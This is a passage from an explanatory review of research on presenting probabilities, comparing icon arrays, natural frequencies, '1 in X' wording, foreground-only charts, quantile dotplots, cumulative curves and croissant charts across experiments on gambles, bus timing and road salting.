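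Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for problems in which the reader must combine counts, and treats a lone "15 in 100" as an ordinary rate. A forecaster who announces a 15% chance of ice has already combined the evidence. The reader has nothing left to add or divide, so the main advantage of natural frequencies does not apply.

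When people have to combine probabilities, icon arrays can help more than written counts (natural frequencies). In *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, participants estimated two probabilities whose true values were 50 points apart. When they answered without giving a number, their estimates were an average of 39 points apart with icon arrays but only 15 with natural frequencies. The estimates were also further apart when the data were believable (34 points) than when they weren't (19 points).

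### A gamble with nothing to combine

Psychologists at California State University, Fresno, tested whether icon arrays improve decisions about a single probability. In each of 75 rounds, 88 students chose whether to try to defuse an imaginary bomb or pass. Success earned 10 points, and an explosion usually lost more. The chance of an explosion was 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, and the size of the loss varied so that trying gained an average of 5 points in a third of the rounds, gained nothing in another third and lost 5 points in the rest. At a 20% chance, for example, the losses work out at 15, 40 and 65 points.

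This is a form of the cost-loss model. Passing gives up a possible 10 points, so the action threshold for passing is 10 / (10 + loss). That is 40% when the loss is 15 points and 13% when it is 65, so a student facing a 20% chance of losing points should try in the first case and pass in the second.

One group saw the chances as percentages. The other saw icon arrays, which were grids of 100 squares with red squares for explosions scattered among blue ones. Luck strongly affected final scores, so the fairest comparison is the score each student could expect from their choices. This averaged 21 points with percentages and 23 with icon arrays. A perfect player would expect 125 points, from 25 favourable rounds worth 5 points each, and someone who ignored the numbers would expect none. Both groups played poorly, and the 2-point difference was not significant. The experiment was too small to rule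 out a modest effect, since the results were consistent with anything from icon arrays lowering the expected score by about 9 points to raising it by about 13.

People often find scattered arrays harder to read than grouped ones, in which the coloured symbols sit together. The researchers therefore ran the game again with 113 new students and added a grouped array with numbers down the side. Expected scores averaged 26 points with percentages, 23 with grouped arrays and 31 with scattered ones, but the differences were again not significant. Neither kind of array clearly helped students tell good gambles from bad ones, or changed their average decision time.

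Scattered arrays led students to take fewer risks than those in the other two groups, mainly when the chance of an explosion was 20% or 25%. They avoided some bad gambles but also some good ones, so a designer who looked only at how often they avoided the risk might have judged the scattered array a success.

The researchers thought that scattered symbols might look more numerous. To test this, they showed 218 other students the same arrays for 1.2 seconds each, too briefly to count the symbols. They described the symbols as red and blue jelly beans, in case scattered bombs had reminded the earlier players of a minefield. Students gave higher estimates for scattered arrays than for grouped ones, and the gap widened as the share of red beans rose from 5% to 25%. The extra caution in the game had grown in the same way. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because players in the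 game had unlimited time to count.

The jelly-bean experiment also suggests why an icon array may lose some of its advantage when someone has to make a decision. Students gave higher answers when asked for the probability of drawing a red bean than when asked for the percentage of red beans. An icon array shows a group, but someone deciding about one bomb, or about ice on one night, has to think about a single event.

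Icon arrays could still help with other decisions. The game included no chances below 5%, which people find harder to picture, and no display that combined an array with a number. Students also saw the result of each attempt immediately, so a recent explosion may have influenced them more than the display did.

### Reading a chart and acting on it

Researchers at the University of Konstanz asked people to make a series of choices between a safer lottery, with a better chance of winning, and a riskier one with a larger prize. In the first experiment, with 37 people, pie charts showed either the chances or the prizes, and numbers showed the other. People chose the safer lottery 75% of the time when the pies showed chances and 85% when they showed prizes. The difference was clearest when the riskier lottery had the higher expected value, so the unfamiliar use of pies for prizes probably made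 some decisions worse. The difference disappeared when 41 other people saw icon arrays instead of pies.

A third experiment gave 48 people every combination of numbers and icon arrays, with 264 choices for each. If every choice had counted towards their pay, they would have won an average of €47.16 when both chances and prizes were numbers and €46.67 when icon arrays showed the chances. This difference was not significant, and people chose the safer lottery about equally often, but they decided faster with the arrays. Average winnings were highest, at €48.44, when numbers showed the chances and icons showed the prizes, though not reliably higher than with numbers for both. The icons seem to have drawn attention to the prizes and led people to take more risks. People did so even when the safer lottery was the better choice, so the display offset their usual caution without helping them judge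 which lottery was better.

In the first experiment of *Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2019), 406 people each estimated probabilities from one of five kinds of chart and chose between lotteries and sure payments. Entering an estimate first might have influenced those choices, so in a second experiment 300 people made only the choices. The second experiment also added a group who saw the chances in text.

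The table gives the results. The risk premium is the lottery's expected value minus the sure payment a person considers equally good, with the difference divided by the expected value. A premium of 0.10 means someone would swap the lottery for a sure payment 10% below its expected value. A negative premium means they would give up the lottery only for a sure payment above its expected value.

| Display | Estimates exactly right | Average error (percentage points) | Median risk premium |
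|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not tested | Not tested | 0.02 |
| Icon array | 73% | 4.6 | 0.00 |
| Pie chart | 60% | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| Bar | 39% | 8.3 | 0.03 |
| Triangle | 14% | 10.5 | −0.66 |
| Circle | 11% | 15.0 | −0.05 |

People read icon arrays most accurately, but those who saw them didn't choose differently overall from those who saw text. Bancilhon and colleagues emphasise that the icon group's median premium was zero, as it would be for someone who always followed expected value. But a median of zero can also result from errors in opposite directions. With every display, people overvalued lotteries with small chances of winning and undervalued those with large ones.

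The triangle and circle groups differed reliably from the text group, so a chart that is hard to read can change decisions. But larger misreadings didn't always produce larger changes. People misjudged circles more than triangles, yet their typical choices with circles were closer to expected value. Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley's 2020 version of *Let's Gamble* gives a correlation of −0.33 between the error in people's estimates and their risk premium. People who overestimated the chance of winning tended to gamble more, but estimation error accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in risk premium.

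### When a grid of tickets helps

Scattered displays had looked more promising in 2011, when Hilbig and Glöckner introduced the Open Sampling format. It shows a lottery as a 10-by-10 grid of upturned raffle tickets in random order, each with its prize printed on it. The format was meant to let people get a fair sample of the possible outcomes by looking around the grid. In two experiments, people decided faster with the grid than with a table of prizes and probabilities. Their choices also followed expected value more closely, though the difference was statistically significant in only one experiment.

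Tiede, Henninger and Kieslich (2021), in *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, tested the grid again in five studies with 1,575 people. In two of the studies, they also changed the display one step at a time to find out which feature helped. They replaced the percentages in the table with counts, then replaced the table with a square divided into areas, then split the areas into 100 tickets with equal prizes grouped together, and finally shuffled the tickets. The next table shows how often people chose the lottery with the higher expected value.

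| Study | People | Table with percentages | Table with counts | Square with areas | Grouped tickets | Scattered tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 121 | 78% | – | – | – | 77% |
| 1b | 272 | 77% | – | – | – | 75% |
| 2a | 529 | 66% | 68% | 68% | 72% | 64% |
| 2b | 410 | 63% | 60% | 66% | 73% | 65% |
| 3 | 243 | 79% | – | – | 82% | 76% |

The two kinds of table differed only in whether they showed counts or percentages, so comparing them is the most direct test of the two formats. Choices were slightly better with counts in one study and slightly worse in the other, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

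The original grid of scattered tickets did not improve choices in any of the five studies. Grouped tickets gave the best results in all three studies that included them, beating percentages by 6, 10 and 3 points. The 3-point gap is only about twice its standard error, but grouped tickets clearly beat scattered ones in all three studies.

The reason grouping helped is less clear. If people only needed to compare areas, the divided square should have worked as well. The grouped grid also prints the prize on every ticket, so a likely large prize fills much of the grid with large numbers. This may give people a rough sense of the average prize without multiplication. Tiede and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If it is right, the benefit may not extend to a forecast of a single harm. An ordinary icon array shows only whether the harm happens, so readers must judge the size of the harm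 separately. That would fit the Fresno game, where grouped arrays didn't help.

All the graphical formats led to faster decisions than the tables. In Study 3, choices took an average of 12.6 seconds with the table, 8.5 with grouped tickets and 7.2 with scattered ones. Saving a few seconds would matter to someone making hundreds of choices, but it would hardly change when a road manager sends out the trucks.

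Graphics don't always save time, either. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023) asked 665 people to imagine having multiple sclerosis and choose among six medicines. Participants saw how many of 100 patients had benefits and side effects, either as numbers or as icon arrays. Without a time limit, people took about 35% longer to choose with icon arrays and chose no better. They also answered fewer factual questions correctly, and a time limit reduced their knowledge more than that of people who saw numbers. Some of the medicines differed by only a few patients in 100, such as 67 and 63 who benefited, so a quick look at the arrays wasn't enough to compare them.

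### "1 in 20" feels riskier than "5 in 100"

People tend to see a risk as larger when it is written as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100", which researchers call the 1-in-X effect. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also affects decisions about real money. They gave 1,039 people £1 each. Participants could give up a few pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Some rated how likely the loss seemed before choosing.

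| Description of the lottery | Certain loss | Rated the chance first? | Chose the lottery at "1 in 20" | Chose the lottery at "5 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 5p | Yes | 52% | 68% |
| Chance only | 5p | No | 60% | 75% |
| Number of tickets | 5p | Yes | 44% | 62% |
| Number of tickets | 5p | No | 29% | 46% |
| Tickets and icon array | 5p | Yes | 66% | 69% |
| Tickets and icon array | 5p | No | 47% | 68% |
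| Tickets and icon array | 6p | No | 55% | 73% |
| Tickets and icon array | 7p | No | 74% | 70% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, fewer people accepted the risk when they saw "1 in 20". Four of the differences were statistically significant, and the effect was clear when the researchers pooled all the data.

Only the last two rows can show whether "1 in 20" led to worse choices. With a certain loss of 5p and a possible loss of 100p, the action threshold is 5%, which equals the chance of losing, so neither choice is a mistake. At 6p, the threshold is 6%, so entering the lottery is better on average. Here "1 in 20" increased the share who wrongly paid from 27% to 45%, but the regret from each mistake was only a penny. At 7p, the wording made no clear difference. The wording may have less influence when the better choice is more obvious, but the differences between the 5p, 6p and 7p results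 could also be due to chance.

Adding an icon array removed the clear difference in how likely the loss seemed, but it didn't reliably stop the wording from affecting people's choices. Pighin and colleagues suggest that a single red losing ticket provokes a stronger emotional reaction than five, even when people know that the chances are the same. When participants saw the array and rated the chance before choosing, the wording hardly affected their choices, possibly because rating the chance made them think about it more carefully.

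Why "1 in 20" seems larger than "5 in 100" is still unclear. One person or ticket may be easier to imagine than five. But when people choose between a tray with 3 red jelly beans in 10 and a tray with 30 in 100, they tend to expect better luck from the tray with 30, so there the larger numbers make the same probability seem higher. The difference may arise because people see both trays together, whereas most experiments on the 1-in-X effect show each person only one format.

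The "1 in X" format also makes changes hard to follow, because X gets larger as the risk gets smaller. Pighin and colleagues describe an experiment by Suk and colleagues (2022) in which two charity campaigns promised the same fall in deaths. One described it as "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other as "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". More people chose the first campaign, and it received larger donations on average. When X is a whole number, the format also has many values for small risks but none between 33% and 50%, or between 50% and 100%. A forecast that rose from 35% to 45% would jump from "1 in 3" to "1 in 2". Counts with a fixed denominator, such as "35 in 100", avoid both problems.

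### Leaving out the people who are unharmed

Some charts show symbols only for the people harmed and give the size of the whole group in words. *Probability size matters* (Okan, Stone and colleagues, 2020) tested these "foreground-only" charts in two experiments about an imaginary disease. In the first, 1,810 people saw how many of 1,000 residents would catch it. Some saw symbols only for the residents who would fall ill, and the others saw symbols for all 1,000.

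Leaving out the healthy residents raised the average perceived risk from 2.9 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared at every probability from 0.1% to 40%, but was generally weaker at the higher ones. Participants also said whether they would recommend a vaccine and how much public money they would spend on the disease. Those answers became clearly more protective only when the risk was 0.1% or 1%.

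This is probably because people struggle to see that a small risk is small when the healthy residents aren't shown. When 400 of 1,000 people fall ill, the risk is large, so hiding the other 600 makes less difference. The distortion is therefore worst at low probabilities, where someone facing a grave harm may have to decide.

A second experiment, with 1,931 people, added vaccines that reduced the risk by 20% or 80%. Again, the foreground-only charts made people keener on vaccination, but only when the original risk was below 20%, and they had little or no effect for the weaker vaccine. They also made understanding worse. When participants estimated how many people would fall ill without a vaccine and with each vaccine, those who had seen the foreground-only charts got an average of 1.58 of the three answers roughly right, compared with 1.82 for those who had seen the full group.

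The study didn't define a risk level at which people should get vaccinated, so it can't show whether the extra interest in vaccination was justified. It also tested an extreme version of the display, in which the charts omitted the number of people affected and disappeared before participants answered. A visible label such as "10 in 1,000" might weaken the effect.

### Mixing formats across options

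Someone comparing several risks may see a chart for one and a number for another. Tiede and Gaissmaier tested the effect of mixing formats by showing three of six medicines as icon arrays and three as numbers. Two of the six were clearly better than their closest alternatives, with either more benefits and no more side effects, or fewer side effects and no fewer benefits. With no time limit, the odds of choosing one of these two were about five times as high when all the medicines appeared as numbers as when the formats were mixed, and four times as high when all appeared as icon arrays.

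People also favoured the medicines with icon arrays. Tiede and Gaissmaier assigned the formats at random, so each would have attracted about half the choices if format had no effect. After adjusting for whether the choice was correct and for participants' skills, they estimated that people chose a medicine with an icon array 65% of the time.

Tiede and Gaissmaier then asked another group to type in the number that each icon array showed before choosing. They got an average of 91% of the numbers right, and their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who had seen a single format. People could convert the arrays into numbers, but most apparently didn't unless asked. A road manager comparing two routes should therefore see the chance of ice in the same format for both, even if the forecasts come from different suppliers.

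### What the reviews found

Ancker and colleagues' reviews are part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that collected experiments up to 2020 on communicating health numbers to the public. The project's experts graded each conclusion by how credible and consistent its supporting findings were.

The first review covers understanding, including whether people can find, remember, compare and calculate with probabilities. It includes 218 findings from 99 articles, but most of the evidence was weak or insufficient because few experiments were similar enough to compare. The results for percentages and counts were mixed. In one highly credible study, people found percentages in a table of drug facts more easily than rates such as "15 in 1,000". Another study found no difference in recall, and two more gave opposite results.

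The second review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers 466 findings on outcomes such as perceived risk, intentions, behaviour and trust. It reports strong evidence that the 1-in-X format makes risks seem larger, although 6 of the 22 relevant findings showed no effect. The evidence is also strong that percentages and rates with denominators such as 100 or 1,000 cause about the same level of concern. This weakens the earlier suggestion by Trevena and colleagues that a count feels riskier than an equivalent percentage. The "1 in X" wording seems to change people's impressions, rather than the use of a count in itself.

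Ancker and colleagues counted 282 findings on how large or worrying a probability seemed, but only 67 on what people did or intended to do. They found moderate or strong evidence that three methods change intentions or behaviour: using the 1-in-X format, adding anecdotes, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. They found equally strong evidence that foreground-only icon arrays change perceived risk, but not that they change behaviour.

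### Does numeracy change the answer?

Most of the decision experiments offer little evidence that icon arrays especially help people with low numeracy, though researchers often recommend them for that group. In the Fresno game, students' ratings of their own numeracy were almost unrelated to their scores. Tiede and colleagues tested numeracy in four of their Open Sampling studies. For each extra correct answer on the test, people chose the lottery with the higher expected value 1 or 2 percentage points more often. The scattered grid helped less numerate people more than others in only one of the four studies, and there was no sign that the benefit of grouping depended on numeracy.

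The best evidence in favour comes from choices between medicines. When all the information appeared as numbers, each extra point on a seven-question numeracy test multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 1.9. With icon arrays, numeracy made almost no difference. Since average accuracy was similar in the two formats, less numerate people may have done better with icon arrays and more numerate people better with numbers. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs a new test.

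If the pattern is real, a designer with a mixed audience could show both formats for every option. Evidence on a related display offers some support. The first review by Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate more accurately from bar charts with printed values than from charts or numbers alone.

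## Do dots work better than smooth curves for uncertain times and amounts?

An icon array is enough when a forecast concerns a single event, such as ice tonight. Many forecasts instead cover a range of possible times or amounts, such as when a bus will come or how low the temperature will fall, and different readers need different parts of that range. A commuter with an important meeting needs to know the earliest time the bus is at all likely to come, while someone meeting friends can accept a larger chance of missing it. Showing the whole range lets each of them apply their own action threshold.

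A density plot shows the range as a smooth curve in which area stands for probability. To find the chance that the bus comes within 10 minutes, a rider has to judge what share of the total area lies to the left of the 10-minute mark. The rider can easily mistake the height of the curve at that mark for a probability. In a cumulative plot, the height at each minute is the chance that the bus will have come by then, or in some versions the chance that it is still to come, so the rider doesn't have to judge areas. But the most likely time is harder to find, because it is where the curve is steepest rather than highest. A quantile dotplot keeps the general shape of the density plot but replaces its area with dots that a reader can count.

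### How to build and read a quantile dotplot

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot for small phone screens. As an example, the road manager's forecast has an expected low of 35°F and a 22% chance of 32°F or below. If the forecast follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 3.9°F.

1. Choose the number of dots. With 20, each dot stands for 5% of the probability.
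2. Divide the forecast into 20 equally likely slices and find the middle of each one, at cumulative probabilities of 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%.
3. Convert these probabilities into temperatures. The first five are 27.4, 29.4, 30.5, 31.4 and 32.1°F.
4. Put a dot at each temperature, and stack dots that would overlap into columns.

Twenty random draws from the forecast would look similar but would change every time, and anywhere from two to seven could easily land at or below 32°F. Evenly spaced slices always give the same picture, with four dots at or below freezing.

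Four dots in 20 is 20%, so counting the dots rounds the 22% to the nearest 5%. At the $6,000 penalty in LeClerc's game, that would cost an ideal reader about 60 cents a night on average. A 20-dot chart is therefore coarse, but the rounding matters little unless the harm is rare and grave. The chart has no dot for a risk below 2.5%, so it is useless to someone with a threshold of 0.1%.

Riders can also start from the risk they are willing to take and find the matching time. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration from the charting tool Vega, describes a rider who is willing to miss 2 buses in 20. This rider counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop at the time the second dot shows. The rule is slightly cautious if each dot is in the middle of its 5% slice of the probability, because the second dot is then at the 7.5% point and the rider would miss only 1.5 buses in 20 on average.

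### How accurately people read the dots

Kay and colleagues tested the chart on 541 people, nine in ten of whom already used a bus-arrival app called OneBusAway. Participants read forecasts in four everyday scenarios and used a slider to estimate two probabilities in each. In one, they were waiting at a stop and estimated the chance that the bus would come within 10 minutes, to judge whether they had time to get coffee. Each person used four displays: a density plot, 20 dots, 100 dots, and 50 thin stripes that crowd together around the more likely times.

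The researchers were most interested in how much the answers varied, because regular riders can learn to correct a consistent error but not a random one. At a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density plot, 13 with 100 dots and 16 with stripes. The density plot's standard deviation was about 1.15 times that of the 20 dots, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 1.26. The paper's abstract calls this a difference in variance, but the ratio is between standard deviations, and the variances differ by a factor of about 1.3.

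When thresholds are evenly spread, average regret grows with the square of the reading error. If people acted on their estimates, 20 dots would therefore reduce the regret from misreading by about a quarter, which is a useful gain. Using 100 dots instead would help little, because it would cut the rounding error from about 1.4 points to 0.3, while people misread the dots by 11 points.

Adding more dots also seems to remove their advantage over a curve, which is that people can count them. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are when there are no more than four or five, and the columns of a 20-dot chart are rarely taller than that. With 100 dots on a phone screen, counting is so tedious that people probably judge areas instead, as they do with a curve.

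People were more confident in their answers with 20 dots, averaging 81 out of 100 compared with 73 for the next best display. Their more confident answers tended to be more accurate only with 20 dots, and even then the link was weak. They rated the dots 43 out of 100 for visual appeal, compared with 66 for the density plot. Many who commented doubted that they could use any of the charts while walking to a bus stop. The experiment tested only how well people understood the charts, so it couldn't show whether the charts would help them catch more buses.

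### Choosing when to catch a bus

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Each of the 408 participants played up to 40 rounds with one display and one scenario. In each round, they saw a new forecast and chose how many minutes from now they would reach the stop. The computer then drew an arrival time at random from the forecast and told them how many coins they had won. They received $1.25 plus a bonus of $0.96 to $2.40, depending on their coins.

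| Scenario | Coins per minute before going to the stop | Coins per minute at the destination | Coins per minute waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV, then brunch with friends | 8 | 14 | −14 |
| At a festival, then home to rest | 14 | 14 | −14 |
| At a museum, then home in the rain | 8 | 17 | −17 |

In the brunch scenario, reaching the stop one minute later is worth 22 coins (8 for the extra television and 14 for waiting a minute less), but it raises the chance of missing the bus. If the next bus came 20 minutes after the first, missing the first would cost 20 × (14 + 14) = 560 coins in extra waiting and lost brunch. Staying home another minute would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of the bus coming in that minute was below 22/560, or about 4%. The best time therefore depends on the shape of each forecast, and a fixed rule such as "accept a 10% chance of missing it" won't always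 give the best time.

Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its expected payoff as a percentage of the highest expected payoff possible for that forecast. The table shows the results by the last round.

| Display | What the rider saw | Quality of choices |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | The most likely arrival time | About 92% of the best payoff |
| Text | A 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus comes at a stated time or later | 60% and 99% versions close to 20 dots; 85% version close to no uncertainty |
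| Interval plot | Bars for the middle 50% and 95% of arrival times | Worse than dots or the cumulative curve |
| Density plot, with or without the middle 50% marked | A smooth curve over arrival times | Worse than dots or the cumulative curve |
| Cumulative curve | The chance at each minute that the bus is still to come | Around 95%, nearly as good as 50 dots |
| 20 dots | 20 equally likely arrival times | Around 95% |
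| 50 dots | 50 equally likely arrival times | 97% |

With 50 dots, people averaged 97% of the best payoff (95% interval 95% to 98%), 5 points higher than with no uncertainty information (2 to 8 points). An individual's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3 points with 50 dots, compared with about 7 when the display gave only the most likely time.

A gain of 5 points is large for this game. Wu and colleagues calculated that a well-chosen fixed time already earns 90% to 96% of the best payoff. People who saw only the most likely arrival time earned near the lower end of that range, while those who saw 50 dots earned just above the upper end.

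Discreteness alone probably doesn't explain the dots' advantage, because people chose nearly as well with the cumulative curve, which is continuous, as with 50 dots. They also chose better with it than with the density plot, which is continuous too. Both the dots and the cumulative curve let a rider find the chance of missing the bus without judging an area. The result is also encouraging for cumulative curves because earlier research had shown that people found them unfamiliar and confusing, especially when using them to find an average.

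Practice also helped people who saw the dots or the cumulative curve, whose choices improved by about 5 points over the rounds. People who saw the 85% text or no uncertainty information improved little. A designer who tested these displays on first-time users might therefore underestimate the best ones.

Oddly, the 60% and 99% sentences worked well, but the 85% sentence didn't. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have read "85%" as almost certain and arrived with too little time to spare, while "60%" sounded risky enough to make them careful. They don't expect 60% or 99% to be the better choice in general. A sentence with one probability gives the rider one point on the curve, and whether that point is useful depends on the forecast and the payoffs. On average, people chose about as well with the 99% sentence as with 20 dots. But their scores varied about 1.3 points more with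 the sentence, so it was probably worse for the people who struggled most.

The bus game is one of the few display experiments in which people chose when to act. However, the forecast didn't change after people saw it, and they couldn't wait for a better one, so the game leaves out part of the timing problem. It also had only about 40 people per display, too few to rank the best three reliably. In the game, 50 dots did slightly better than 20. This doesn't conflict with Kay and colleagues' recommendation to use small numbers of dots, because they never tested 50.

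### Better estimates without better choices

Fernandes and colleagues expected their result to apply to other decisions, because the displays that helped people choose were also the ones earlier studies had found easiest to read. But Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) found in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* that the displays that are easiest to read don't always help people choose. Wu and colleagues later reanalysed this study, which used a fantasy-sports game.

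The 622 participants saw two forecasts of their team's score, one with a new player and one without. They could pay $1 million in game money for the player to improve their chance of winning a $3.17 million prize. That chance was 50% without the player, so paying was worthwhile only if the player would raise it above about 82% (50% + 1/3.17). In these forecasts, that threshold corresponded to a 74% chance that the team would score more with the player than without. Participants estimated the chance that the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay.

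Each person saw one of four displays: 95% intervals, density plots, 20-dot charts or hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations that show one possible outcome at a time. In this study, the animation showed 2.5 pairs of possible scores a second, and viewers could estimate the chance of scoring more with the new player by noting how often the score with that player was higher. Kay and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such animations worked better than error bars on some tasks, though viewers need more time for a more precise answer.

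The average error in the estimates was 8.6 percentage points with dots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animated draws and 14.8 with intervals. Dots clearly produced the most accurate estimates, even though counting them doesn't answer this question directly. The animated draws came closest to showing the answer directly, but estimates made from them weren't reliably better than those from density plots or intervals.

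Dots didn't have the same advantage when people made decisions. When the forecasts were narrow, participants with density plots were nearly unbiased, while those with dots bought the player slightly too often. When the forecasts were wide, everyone bought too readily. On average, they started paying when the chance of winning was 9.5 percentage points below the level that made paying worthwhile, and density plots and intervals produced the least bias. Participants with dots were more sensitive to how much a player would help, but the best and worst displays differed by only about 1 percentage point in the chance of winning.

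People's descriptions of their strategies help explain this. Of the 442 who described what they looked at, 62% mentioned the distance between the two forecasts but not their widths. The same distance means a near-certain improvement if both forecasts are narrow and a doubtful one if they are wide. A rider with a deadline can count the dots before it, but someone comparing two forecasts can still judge by distance alone, which is easy but misleading, whether the display uses dots or a curve.

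Kale and colleagues also tested whether marking the average with a line would lead people to ignore the rest of the forecast. The line changed the average error in people's estimates by at most 1.5 points. In decisions, it usually made existing biases slightly worse, by about 2 points in the chance of winning, but it removed the bias when 20-dot charts showed narrow forecasts. Fernandes and colleagues found in pilot tests that printing the most likely arrival time beside a display made little difference. Designers can therefore probably include the single best guess people ask for without losing much of the benefit of a fuller display.

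The road-salting study by Stokes and colleagues compared dots and curves in a task much closer to the manager's. For each of 12 nights, participants decided whether to salt the roads, and they received a bonus of 5 cents for every $1,000 left in their budget. In the first experiment, 109 people got forecasts as charts, text or speech. The chart was either a 20-dot plot or a density plot, and the text and speech were either plain or made vaguer with words such as "might". The researchers pooled the three more concrete versions (dots, plain text and plain speech), compared them with the three vaguer ones, and found no effect on salting, confidence or trust.

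In the second experiment, 136 of the 396 people used one of five kinds of chart. According to the researchers' fitted curves, people with dots switched to salting at almost exactly the right forecast temperature, while people with a density plot that faded at the edges were more cautious and switched at forecasts about 0.3°F warmer. With a standard deviation of about 1°F, that means they started salting at about a 23% chance of freezing instead of the correct 33%. But the type of chart didn't reliably predict the switching temperature across all five, so this is weak evidence in favour of dots.

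The second experiment also weakens the study's most striking result. Listeners left roads unsalted too often in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second. They again trusted the spoken forecasts more, at least compared with charts. Spoken forecasts therefore seem to raise trust, but their effect on decisions is uncertain.

### Gaps between dots and draws that look like data

Dots make probability more concrete, but readers can take them too literally. Dots spread out towards the edges of a chart because each one stands for a wider range of values there. Jessica Hullman, in *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, gives the example of a 20-dot chart with two dots stacked near its right edge, at about 12, and none between 13 and 14. A reader might wrongly conclude that there is exactly a 10% chance of a value near 12 and no chance of one between 13 and 14.

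The salting chart would have the same problem. Its lowest dot is at 27.4°F, but there is a 2.5% chance that the night will be colder than that. The fifth dot, at 32.1°F, would partly cover the 32°F line, so a manager might count four dots, four and a half or five.

Hullman considers some remedies and finds a drawback in each. Wider dots at the edges would fill the gaps, but readers might think bigger dots mark more likely values. A smooth curve behind the dots would show that the values in between are possible, but it would bring back the areas the dots were meant to replace.

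Viewers may also mistake imagined outcomes for records of real ones. Hullman describes an animation that repeatedly redraws 50 data points to show how uncertain a trend is. A chief executive who watched it might think the company had far more data than it did. Hullman asks how much this misunderstanding should matter if the animation still leads to better decisions. Perhaps it matters little for a single decision, but it could matter later, when the executive has to decide whether to pay for more data.

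Explaining the chart can reduce some of these problems. In the first pilot test by Stokes and colleagues, people ranked the dotplot as vaguer than the density plot, and some said they had never seen one before. In the second, which included an explanation, people ranked the dotplot as more concrete. Kay and colleagues also gave a short tutorial before each display, so their results come from readers who had just learned what a dot means, which a bus app can't assume of its users.

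### Cutting the curve into slices

In *Croissant Charts*, Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla (2026) tried to combine dots that people can count with a curve that has no gaps. They first asked 601 people how they had read either density plots or dotplots. People with density plots compared heights, areas, widths and slopes, often wrongly. Some thought a wider curve meant a higher probability when the opposite was true. People with dotplots mostly counted the dots, though some were confused when no dot lined up with the value they were looking for.

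A croissant chart keeps the density curve and divides it vertically into 10 or 20 equally likely slices, with a small dot in each. A reader can count whole slices and then judge how far a threshold cuts into the next one. On a salting chart with 20 slices, the 32°F line would fall a little before the middle of the fifth slice, so the manager could see that the chance of freezing was between 20% and 25%.

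In the main test, 808 people saw pairs of forecasts for two substances in seawater and chose which substance was more likely to be at or below a given concentration. They could also answer that neither was. The two forecasts always had different spreads, and the narrower one was always correct. Half the participants saw charts with equal areas, and the other half saw charts scaled to equal heights, as designers often do to save space.

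With density plots, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high when the curves had equal areas as when they had equal heights. Fygenson and Padilla had found the same problem with equal heights in an earlier study. With equal areas, the narrower forecast has the taller curve, so people could get the right answer by comparing heights. Scaling made no clear difference to dotplots, since it doesn't change the number of dots.

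The next table compares the other charts with density plots when all were the same height. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a correct answer were twice as high as with a density plot. The second column shows the calculated maximum difference between the two probabilities at any threshold, assuming both forecasts have the same centre.

| Standard deviations compared | Largest possible difference (percentage points) | 20 dots | Croissant, 20 slices | Croissant, 10 slices |
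|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 21 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 and 5 | 12 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 and 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The dotplot was easily the best chart for the first three pairs and the worst for the last. Fygenson and colleagues predicted this failure, reasoning that two similar forecasts have nearly identical stacks of dots. The second column may explain why the change is so abrupt. One dot is worth 5 points, and the forecasts in the last pair differ by at most half a dot, so people who count will often get the same number for both. More dots would increase the chart's resolution, but Kay and colleagues' results suggest that people would then stop counting.

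Someone who answers "neither" for the last pair is wrong by the experiment's scoring but would have little to regret in a real choice. For real choices, then, the dotplot's large lead on the first three pairs matters more than its failure on the last.

The croissant chart with 20 slices was better than the density plot for all four pairs. With 10 slices, the advantage was clear for only two, the most and the least different. The new charts encouraged counting, but much less than dots did. In total, 33% of people who saw 20 slices and 23% of those who saw 10 reported counting, compared with 68% of those who saw dots. People using the new charts also became less accurate when the researchers changed them from equal areas to equal heights, so the slices didn't clearly solve the problem they were designed for.

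All the forecasts in this test were symmetrical bell curves, whereas bus arrival times usually have a long tail of late buses. Participants compared probabilities and had nothing to gain or lose from their choices. The croissant chart is a promising way to show a continuous forecast, but nobody has yet tested it in a task like the bus game.

### When a smooth curve hides something

The studies above used forecasts with smooth, single-peaked shapes, which suit density plots. Real forecasts can have sudden steps or sharp limits. For example, if a bus never leaves before its scheduled time, a smoothed curve may still show a small chance that it leaves a minute early.

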